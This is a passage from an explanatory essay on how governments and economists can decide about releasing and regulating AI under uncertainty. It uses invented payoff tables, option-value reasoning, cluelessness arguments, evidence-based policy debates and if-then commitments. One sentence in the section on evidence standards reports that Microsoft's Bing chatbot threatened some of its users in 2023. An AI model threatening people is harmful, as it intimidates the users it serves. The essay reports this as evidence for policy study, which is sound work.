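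The formula adds up individual results, so it assumes no spillovers. Where AI does have spillovers, as in hiring, giving it to two thirds of a country may not produce two thirds of the benefit or harm of giving it to everyone.

In *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023) found that in a broad class of problems where the data leave a range of possible effects, a planner who follows maximin does best to ignore the data. In the invented table, for example, a government that follows maximin halts whether the chance of harm is 10% or 0.1%, so a study that moved the estimate from one to the other would not change its decision. They also found that when the range is wide enough, minimax regret has infinitely many solutions, each of which sometimes makes the recommendation at random. Two governments with the same evidence and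 the same rule could therefore act differently.

### Plans that survive many futures

Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, took another approach while working on problems such as climate change. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) ask which actions today would serve our long-term interests, rather than what the long-term future will bring. Their method, robust decision making, starts from a proposed plan. Analysts use computer models to test the plan in many futures, each with different assumptions, and look for the combinations of assumptions that make it do badly. They then revise the plan and test it again. Lempert and Popper consider a plan robust if it does reasonably well compared with the alternatives, whatever future comes.

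A small version of the method needs only the formula for choosing between fast and staged. For a range of values of L and D, the table below gives the chance of harm below which fast has the higher expected value.

| What staging gives up in the benign world | Avoids damage of 30 | Avoids damage of 180 | Avoids damage of 1,980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 30 | 50% | 14% | 1.5% |
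| 60 | 67% | 25% | 3% |

The officials who put the chance of harm at 2% and 30% can sometimes make the same choice without settling their dispute. If they agree that a fast release could do 1,980 more damage than a staged one, and that staging gives up no more than 30, both should stage the release. If they think the extra damage is 180 and staging gives up 30, only the official who puts the chance at 30% should stage it, and more research on the probability would be worth funding.

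Plans can also include rules for changing course. Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005), in *Shaping the Future*, give the example of a climate policy with a safety valve, which ensures that countries reduce emissions but limits the cost. A government that staged the release of an AI system could likewise commit in advance to widening access while the damage stays below an agreed level and narrowing it otherwise.

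Analysts still have to choose which futures to include. If they include far-fetched ones without weighing how likely they are, a good plan may look fragile because it does badly in a future that almost nobody expects. They also cannot include an effect that nobody has thought of, a weakness that economic models of AI share.

### What is waiting worth?

The comparison of fast and staged has so far left out the main reason for going slowly, which is the chance to learn along the way. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) analyses the development of a wild area, which nobody can undo. If people may later learn how valuable the wilderness is, leaving it alone for now is worth more than an ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits implies, because a country that waits can still build later. This holds even for a planner who is not averse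 to risk. The economist Claude Henry reached a similar result, also in 1974. According to the OECD, the extra value of waiting requires uncertainty, an irreversible step and an opportunity to learn.

To add learning to the invented table, suppose that staging reveals which world the country is in. If the world is benign, the government switches to a full release, late, and the total payoff is 90. If it is harmful, the government stops, at a cost of 20. At a 10% chance of harm the average is

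0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × (−20) = 79,

which beats the 70 from a fast release. A government that maximises expected value now prefers to stage the release, although it is no more cautious than before.

Staging may also reveal nothing, and then it is worth 61, as before. If q is the chance that it reveals the answer, its expected value is

79q + 61(1 − q) = 61 + 18q,

and this exceeds 70 only if q is greater than one half.

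The 18 is what economists call the quasi-option value, the value of the information gained by not committing yet. The 9 by which staging with certain learning beats a fast release also subtracts what the country gives up by going slowly. Quoting the 18 as the advantage of waiting therefore overstates that advantage. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, explains that two traditions in economics use the term "option value" for these two different quantities.

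The value of waiting therefore depends on whether the effects in question can be measured before the wait ends. A staged release should show within a school year whether an AI tutor teaches arithmetic badly, so q is close to one. If AI reduces the hiring of beginners, a release by region could reveal some of the effect within a few years. A two-year delay would almost certainly not reveal a change of one percentage point a year in national productivity growth. Staging by region may never reveal a general loss of trust, because people in every region read the same news. The argument for a pause to allow more study is sound only for effects that the study could detect.

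How a government stages the release also changes q. If every region receives a weak version of the system in the same month, researchers have no comparison group. If randomly chosen regions receive the full version a year early, researchers can compare them with the rest, at least for effects that stay within a region.

Measurements can also be wrong. Suppose that, in the harmful world, the studies miss the harm in a fraction f of cases, and the government then releases the system fully and loses 200. The expected value of staging is then 79 − 18f, which falls to 61 when f is one, the same as if the government had learned nothing. A trial on individuals could produce such an error. In the industry of a hundred firms, every trial found that AI raised a firm's earnings, even though universal adoption lowered them.

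Irreversibility can also count against delay. The OECD points out that the losses a policy causes may be as permanent as the damage it prevents. Patients whom a medical AI could have saved may die while a government studies it, and a country's researchers may move abroad permanently. Arrow and Fisher's argument favours whichever choice keeps more options open, and with AI that need not be the slower one.

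### How fast should a transformative technology spread?

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector in their model uses an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may or may not turn out to have very harmful uses. If it does, the damage begins at an unknown date, and some sectors that have adopted it cannot switch back. Their example is schools, which might be unable to give up chatbots even after finding that pupils learn less with them. A planner who maximises expected value moves a sector to the new technology when

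extra output this year > (chance that the harm appears this year) × (chance that the sector cannot switch back) × (loss from being stuck).

Each year without visible harm lowers the planner's estimate of the probability that the new technology is harmful. In their numerical example, that estimate starts at 20%, and the harm, if it exists, takes 20 years to appear on average, so four years without visible harm lower the estimate only to 17%. Half of the sectors cannot switch back to the old technology, and the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2% a year, and the new one by either 2.6% or 3.8%. The table applies their formula to these numbers.

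| Years without harm | Planner's estimate of the danger | Best share of sectors using the new technology, if it improves by 2.6% a year | The same, if it improves by 3.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption starts very slowly and then accelerates. After the first couple of decades, it should also be slower for the technology that improves faster. Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage, so faster improvement increases the potential harm. And when a technology improves quickly, most of its value lies in the distant future, so a delay of a few years sacrifices relatively little.

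The result depends on the damage being larger than the sector's output. In sectors where the damage would be smaller, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner, though still gradually. The 20% is double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI researchers, to allow for lesser harms, and Acemoglu and Lensman stress that nobody knows the true values. They also assume that society can't reduce misuse by regulating how people use the technology. If it can, faster adoption may be better.

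Firms in the model adopt AI too quickly, because they bear only part of the damage they might cause. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. A social media company may profit from AI-generated disinformation that harms a democracy, so one of the most dangerous uses could come first. A uniform tax on AI would slow adoption everywhere but leave that order unchanged, whereas keeping AI out of the most dangerous sectors until the danger looks small would move those uses later.

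The model's most important assumption here is that society learns as time passes, at the same rate whether 1% or 100% of sectors use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this by saying that people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. Gans shows that the conclusion can reverse if people learn mainly by using the technology. Faster adoption then reveals the harms sooner, and the case for it is stronger if society can reverse course. In the invented table, suppose a government that released the system to everyone could notice the damage and undo it at a total cost of 50 instead of 200. If society learned nothing from staging, fast would then beat staged as long as the chance of harm was below one half.

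The right assumption probably differs from one effect to another. Testers can find out in a laboratory whether a model helps people write computer viruses, but not what happens to wages when most firms use it. For effects like the one on wages, a small release is safe partly because it changes little, which also means it reveals little.

### Consequences that nobody can foresee

All of these methods start with a list of possible consequences. The philosopher James Lenman argued in "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000) that the list is always far too short. He imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman on a whim, which makes possible Adolf Hitler's birth many generations later. Almost any act changes who meets whom and when, and so which children are born, and those children's actions change the world in turn. Lenman aimed this at consequentialism, the view that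 the right act is the one with the best consequences. As lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) present the argument, if we can foresee only a tiny fraction of an act's consequences, a consequentialist can't say whether even Hitler acted wrongly, and since he plainly did, consequentialism is false.

Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, rejects the replies that an act's distant effects fade and that the good and bad ones cancel out. The number of people whose identity an act affects grows over time, and the sum of random gains and losses tends to move further from zero as their number rises. We therefore can't be much more than 50% confident that any act will turn out better than its alternative.

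Greaves nonetheless thinks that most of this ignorance is harmless, because decisions depend on expected consequences. Helping an old woman across the road might lead to a dictator's birth in the next century, but for every such story there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does so, and the two cancel out. Lenman had objected that treating unknown possibilities as equally likely leads to contradictions. A book's chance of being red seems to be one half if the options are red and not red, but one tenth if they are ten different colours. Greaves answers that this rules out treating unknown possibilities as equally likely in every case, but that doing so clearly works for the matched stories about the old woman.

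*Clues for Consequentialists* (Burch-Brown, 2014) uses statistics to show that certain patterns of action tend to have better results even if we can't foresee most consequences. Suppose an act has a foreseeable benefit of 1, and its unforeseen effects are random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 100. A single such act is better than doing nothing only about 50.4% of the time. But 10,000 independent acts have a total foreseeable benefit of 10,000, while the standard deviation of their combined random effects grows only to 10,000, so the total is positive about 84% of the time. This gives little reassurance to a government that makes only one such choice about AI.

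It also doesn't help with what Greaves calls complex cluelessness, where we have real reasons to expect large unforeseen effects in both directions and no clear way to weigh them. Her main example is giving out mosquito nets to save children from malaria. This also changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments for and against a larger population. Large government decisions have the same structure, and the spread of AI through schools and offices surely does too. AI might free people for better work, or it might leave them unable to do the work that remains, and the arguments on each side are too different in kind to cancel out.

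Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, thinks the problem is more tractable than that. If a side effect is systematic, occurring in many places and circumstances, researchers can study it. GiveWell, for example, examined whether mosquito nets breed resistant mosquitoes or damage local markets for nets, among other possible harms, and concluded that none was likely to outweigh the benefits. If a side effect depends on an unlikely chain of coincidences, people can ignore it, as with the old woman. For AI, this leaves open the effects that are systematic but have no track record or comparison group.

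Greaves has suggested that people troubled by complex cluelessness should aim directly at the far future, for example by reducing the risk of human extinction. Friederich replies that such efforts are even more likely to backfire. Cutting nuclear arsenals could make a first strike more tempting, and a company that builds advanced AI to do it more safely than its rivals could hasten the danger it fears.

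An online essay that shares Greaves's title, *Cluelessness*, draws a much stronger conclusion than she does. It argues that we are unaware of so many possible consequences that our estimates are too vague to compare any two actions, so nobody who cares impartially about all consequences is justified in preferring one action to another. A critic replies that people should always settle on exact probabilities and correct any estimate they have reason to think is biased. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails, which would make the problem worse than she believes.

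Greaves is unsure how deep the problem goes. People face the same kind of problem when they choose a career or decide whether to have children, and most manage to choose. She explores the idea that someone in this position should hold a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose the officials in the invented example can say only that the chance of harm lies between 5% and 30%. Fast has the higher expected value at the bottom of that range and staged at the top, so the officials do not know which to choose. Greaves considers three ways to describe such a position: both paths are permissible, neither is, or it is indeterminate which one is. She finds the third most promising, because it would explain why such choices feel uncomfortable.

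If the payoffs are right, the officials can still conclude that they should not halt on any of the three descriptions, because staging is better than halting at every probability in their range. For each of the three paths to be best at some probability in the range, the range would have to stretch from below one in seven to above seven in nine.

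## Should governments act before the evidence arrives?

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. A society can change a new technology cheaply at first, but nobody yet knows enough about its effects to say what to change. By the time people know the effects, they depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was a British royal commission of the 1900s, whose members thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. The commission could not have foreseen how thoroughly cars would reshape cities.

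The invented figures below combine both sides of the dilemma for a government that can pass one rule to limit some harm from AI. The longer it waits, the more likely it is to pick a rule that works, but the less harm any rule can still prevent. A rule that doesn't work has no effect.

| Year the government acts | Chance that its rule works | Share of the harm a working rule prevents | Expected share prevented |
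|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 100% | 20% |
| 3 | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| 6 | 70% | 50% | 35% |
| 10 | 90% | 20% | 18% |

Acting at once is about as bad as waiting ten years, but the government can do better than either. If better records raised the chance of a working rule in year 3 to 75%, the government would prevent 60% of the harm. If firms and schools kept the ability to manage without AI, so that a rule in year 6 could still prevent 80% of the harm, the government would prevent 56%.

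The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of research with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, calls a similar problem the evidence dilemma. Governments may entrench useless or harmful rules if they act on thin evidence, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious damage. The best AI systems improve from month to month, while a major law usually takes years. Developers also know things about their systems that they don't publish, so governments may never see some of the evidence unless they ask for it.

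### How much evidence is enough?

Some people want strong evidence of harm before governments adopt new rules. In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models, saying that the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence. The International Center for Law & Economics' *The AI Jobs Panic Is Still Waiting on the Evidence* (2026) applies this view to jobs. It acknowledges that some young workers face real pressure, but finds no evidence of widespread job losses. It recommends "strategic forbearance", or enforcing existing laws and updating old ones without adding detailed new rules while the technology is still changing.

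Governments have misjudged new technologies before. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* describes how American officials feared that encryption software would hide criminals' messages, so they controlled its export, proposed government back doors and began a criminal investigation of a programmer. Courts and later officials undid these restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

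Waiting for evidence, like pausing for more study, makes sense only for effects that the evidence could reveal in time. A general loss of trust is not such an effect, so a government that promises to act on it once the evidence arrives has in practice decided not to act, and it needs another argument for that decision.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that a high standard of evidence creates a bias towards inaction. Researchers study what they can measure, so a government that follows only their findings will neglect the rest. Companies also choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users in 2023, the company never published a report explaining why. Casper and colleagues also point out that the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries delayed regulation for years by calling for more research.

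The tobacco comparison offers limited support for acting before the evidence arrives, because by the mid-1960s doctors already had strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer and the industry was denying it. For many effects of AI, such evidence is missing, and it could show benefits as well as harms. The ozone layer is a closer precedent. Governments signed the first treaty to limit CFCs in September 1987, about two weeks before scientists announced the aircraft measurements that firmly linked the Antarctic ozone hole to chlorine. The treaty's first version would only have halved production, but governments had also agreed to review the science regularly, and in 1990 they decided on a full phase-out.

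Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how developers work. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They argue that limited evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce evidence. They list 15 process rules, including registration of the most advanced models, independent risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the EU had fully adopted nine as of February 2025, and the United States had fully adopted one.

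Opponents fear that such rules will burden developers and lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest developers have already promised to do much of this work. They add that if the information later persuades a democracy to adopt stricter rules, that is no reason to withhold it. The reply about burdens is less convincing for small firms, which have made no such promises, so its strength depends on which developers a rule covers.

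The two camps disagree less than they seem to. One of the articles that Casper and colleagues criticise, by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, asked for a high standard of evidence only before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. In 2025 Bommasani and many of the same researchers proposed that policy should speed up the production of evidence. They want governments to encourage outside testing before release and to require companies to disclose more. They also want legal protection for researchers who test a model's safeguards by trying to get round them, which companies' terms of service often forbid. Casper and colleagues propose most of these measures too. The remaining dispute is mostly about how much evidence governments need before adopting a substantive rule.

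Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that experts will ever agree on AI's risks. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they recommend resilience, meaning steps taken now that would limit the damage from many kinds of shock. These steps include more technical expertise in government and stronger defences against cyberattacks. Their later essay adds better screening of synthetic DNA orders, which would help against biological attacks whether or not the attackers used AI.

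Many of these measures work even if nobody knows what caused the harm. Unemployment benefits support a programmer who has lost her job, whether the reason was AI, interest rates or poor management. A government can improve these benefits while economists are still arguing about the cause. The benefits do much less for a graduate who never gets a first job, since in many countries she would not qualify.

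Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that some of their proposals, such as wide access to open models, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control if one were built. They also admit that governments have invested little in resilience. Resilience requires many agencies to spend money and work together, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. *Radical Optionality*, an online essay, starts from the real possibility that AI will transform society within ten years, and also recommends building the capacity to govern it before anyone knows exactly what that will require.

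### "We Must Act Now"

On 13 July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, published a short statement on AI and the economy. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) lists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham as its organisers. Two days later it had nearly 2,000 signatories, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). The signatories wrote that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. They called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act now to understand the economics of this change and to build institutions that steer AI towards complementing people.

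The organisers acknowledged how little they could foresee. Brynjolfsson said AI's capabilities were advancing far faster than economists' understanding of their consequences, and Cunningham compared the situation to "driving in the fog". The statement contains no forecast of job losses or gains and recommends no particular law. A month earlier, the *Wall Street Journal* had asked 16 leading economists about AI's net effect on jobs. Eight expected no change, five expected losses and three expected growth, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026), a blog post that shares the statement's title.

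Even the basic measurements are in dispute. *We are driving in the fog* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compared five measures of exposure to AI and found that they differed most for telemarketers, tax preparers and writers, the workers people most often describe as at risk.

John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, replied that policymakers can't steer a technology "before they have any idea what they're doing". He was glad nobody had steered the steam engine, and thought the people who steered nuclear power had destroyed it. Daron Acemoglu, who signed the statement, answered that AI already has a direction. In his view, companies pursuing artificial general intelligence are in effect working to displace people from meaningful work.

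Cochrane's objection is much stronger against steering AI than against studying its effects. Ignorance is a reason to collect evidence, but it doesn't tell a government which products to favour. To justify such a choice, Acemoglu needs evidence that AI built to assist workers would serve them better than AI built to replace them. The payroll records contain such a correlation for young workers, but no proof of cause. Korinek would answer Cochrane that there is little time. He said that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late", and that steam, electricity and computers gave societies decades to adapt, while AI may give them only a few years.

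### Measures that would create comparisons

People who disagree about steering AI could still agree to collect evidence. Each of the measures below would reveal some effects and miss others.

| Measure | What it could identify | Main cost | Does competition allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staggered release by region | Effects that stay mostly within a region, such as those on school results | People in later regions wait for the benefits | Yes in public services, but a firm that does it alone may lose customers |
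| Groups kept without access | Lasting effects on a user's own skills and work | Members lose a useful tool | Yes for small groups, though members can switch to a rival's product |
| Baseline surveys | Changes in things that nobody yet records, such as trust | Interviewers' pay | Yes |
| Researcher access to usage data | Who uses AI and for which tasks | Risks to privacy and trade secrets | Mostly only if a law binds every firm |
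| Incident reporting | How often sudden harms and near misses occur | Paperwork and bad publicity | Mostly only if a law binds every firm |
| Layoff reporting | How many layoffs employers blame on AI | Paperwork | Yes, since the burden is small and rivals share it |

In 1998 Mexico staggered the start of a program that paid poor rural families whose children attended school. It couldn't enrol everyone at once, so it randomly chose 320 of 506 villages to start first, and the other 186 waited about a year and a half. A health service buying an AI assistant for doctors could likewise choose at random the order in which its regions receive it, without losing any customers to a rival.

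The number of regions limits what such a comparison can detect. Suppose that the share of school leavers who find work changes by different amounts in different regions, with a standard deviation of 2 points. If half of N regions get the system early, the comparison reliably detects an effect of

2.8 × 2 × √(4/N) points,

or 3.5 points with ten regions, 1.8 with 40 and 1.1 with 100. Most regions already have chatbots, so a government can only stagger newer systems. The result would be the effect of getting them sooner. If employers in the later regions stop hiring because they know the system is coming, the effect will look smaller than it is.

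A company could withhold a new feature from 1% of its users for a year and lose little revenue. It would learn how the feature changes users over time, but little about the effects on everyone else. The people who agree to go without AI also become less typical as it spreads. METR found this when programmers began refusing to work without it. A law can exclude a whole group, as Australia's age limit for social media does, but that group isn't randomly chosen.

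**Baseline surveys** need no company's consent. Interviewing the same 20,000 people every year would cost $2 million a year at a hypothetical $100 per interview. It is too late to collect baseline data from 2021, but a survey in early 2027 could still record how often people see friends, or whether they believe the videos they watch, before the next generation of AI arrives. Surveys alone can't separate AI's influence from other changes, so they are most useful alongside one of the other measures.

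If a random sample of workers agreed to connect their chatbot histories to their payroll records, researchers would have the link between workers and tasks that Yin and Ogut lacked. But developers have reasons to keep information to themselves, as Bengio and colleagues point out, and a company that publishes how customers use its product also informs its competitors. One model for access is the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms to share data with approved researchers. Researchers could work with chatbot records in secure facilities, as they already do with tax records.

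*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, in which AI researchers from many countries set out points of agreement, asks policymakers to create reporting systems that generate evidence from the leading developers. The EU AI Act already requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, and California has had a similar requirement since January 2026. But the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* warns that the European requirement has important limits and that some incidents may go unreported. It illustrates this risk with two 2026 cases, one involving RubyGems, a library of shared software, and the other a breach of an Australian government health portal.

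Regulators can estimate how much they are missing with a method that biologists use to count fish. Suppose that companies report 40 incidents in a year, journalists independently find 30, and 12 are on both lists. The journalists' list suggests that companies report 12 of every 30 incidents, so the total is about

40 × 30 / 12 = 100.

If serious incidents are more likely to appear on both lists, the true number is higher. Even a perfect count would cover only harms that someone noticed and traced to AI.

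The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, by Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner, would require major American companies to report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department. The bill was still a proposal in May 2026, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027. New York has barred its state agencies from using AI to displace workers, and California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on AI and job losses in May 2026.

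Employers may not know whether AI caused a layoff. Some may blame AI to impress investors, and others may avoid mentioning it for fear of bad publicity. Since March 2025, New York has asked employers that file notices of mass layoffs whether automation was a cause, and in the first few months none said yes.

Even honest answers could be misleading. In the industry of a hundred firms, a firm without AI loses income because its rivals have adopted it. If that firm lays off workers, it can truthfully report that it has no AI and that its sales fell. Most of the gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found among young workers also came from reduced hiring, which layoff reports miss. A better law would have employers report facts they know, such as which AI tools they adopted and when, and how many people they hire in each age group and occupation. Researchers could then compare firms and estimate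 the causes themselves.

### The effect of the policy is also unknown

Cochrane's remark about nuclear power depends on what would have happened if regulators had left the industry alone, which nobody can observe. The result might have been cheap, clean electricity, or a serious accident that ended the industry sooner. Regulating AI raises the same problem. If a government delays powerful AI systems for two years and no disaster follows, the delay may have prevented one, or there may have been none to prevent. The delay may also have moved research to another country. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that we can't be sure whether any policy, including inaction, will do good or harm.

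Differences between jurisdictions provide part of an answer. In 1988 Californians voted to raise the state's cigarette tax by 25 cents a pack and to spend part of the money on campaigns against smoking. Alberto Abadie, Alexis Diamond and Jens Hainmueller estimated the effect in 2010 with a method called synthetic control. They looked for a weighted mixture of other states whose cigarette sales had closely followed California's before the tax. The best match combined Utah, Nevada, Montana, Colorado and Connecticut, which gives

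effect = California's sales − (w₁ × Utah's sales + w₂ × Nevada's sales + …),

where the weights w₁, w₂ and so on add up to 1. By 2000 Californians were buying about 26 fewer packs a year per person than the mixture predicted.

The same method could estimate how hiring changes when a state requires a person to review every job application that AI rejects. It would be much less useful for learning how a law changes AI itself, because a few companies supply the same models to every state. If a company responds to a California law by changing its model for all customers, the effect of that change becomes part of the missing intercept.

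Countries that agree on common rules can no longer compare the effects of different ones. Bengio and colleagues list less experimentation among the drawbacks of international coordination. They also note that without coordination, firms can move to places with looser rules and harms can cross borders. The case for common rules is therefore strongest where one country's mistake endangers others, such as when AI could help someone make biological weapons. Countries lose little by having different rules on chatbots in primary schools, and they could learn a good deal from the results.

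If developers must document their safety tests and their reasons for delaying or changing a system, investigators can later count how often a rule changed a decision, but they still have to judge what would have happened if the developer had decided otherwise.

### Deciding in advance what will count

A government can also say beforehand which result would make it change course. Such if-then commitments let people with different expectations agree on a plan, though they don't reveal a policy's full effect. Someone who thinks AI will harm school leavers and someone who doesn't can both accept a rule to stop expanding a system if regions that get it early fall too far behind those that get it later, because each expects the results to support their view.

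Before it sees the results, a government that sets a threshold for stopping an expansion has to decide whether false alarms or missed harms are worse. In the example with 40 regions, the difference between early and late regions has a standard error of about 0.63 points. Suppose the government stops the expansion whenever school leavers' employment in the early regions falls 1.25 points behind, and checks every quarter for three years. Each check has a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, so if the checks are independent, the chance of at least one in twelve is about 26%. Raising the threshold to 1.9 points cuts that chance to under 2%, but a real harm of 1.5 points would then set off the alarm in only 26% of checks, compared with 65% at the lower threshold.

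AI companies already make commitments of this kind. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Many of these frameworks list capabilities that would trigger stronger safeguards, such as meaningful help with building a biological weapon. Most of these commitments are voluntary, and a company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't.

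The trigger can also go out of date. Some laws apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, but developers can now improve a model by giving it more computing power each time it answers. A trigger based on what happens to people, such as a fall in school results, lasts longer but comes into force only after some harm has occurred. A government that fears falling behind other countries could promise to pause if they pause too, but each country would first need a way to check what the others are measuring.
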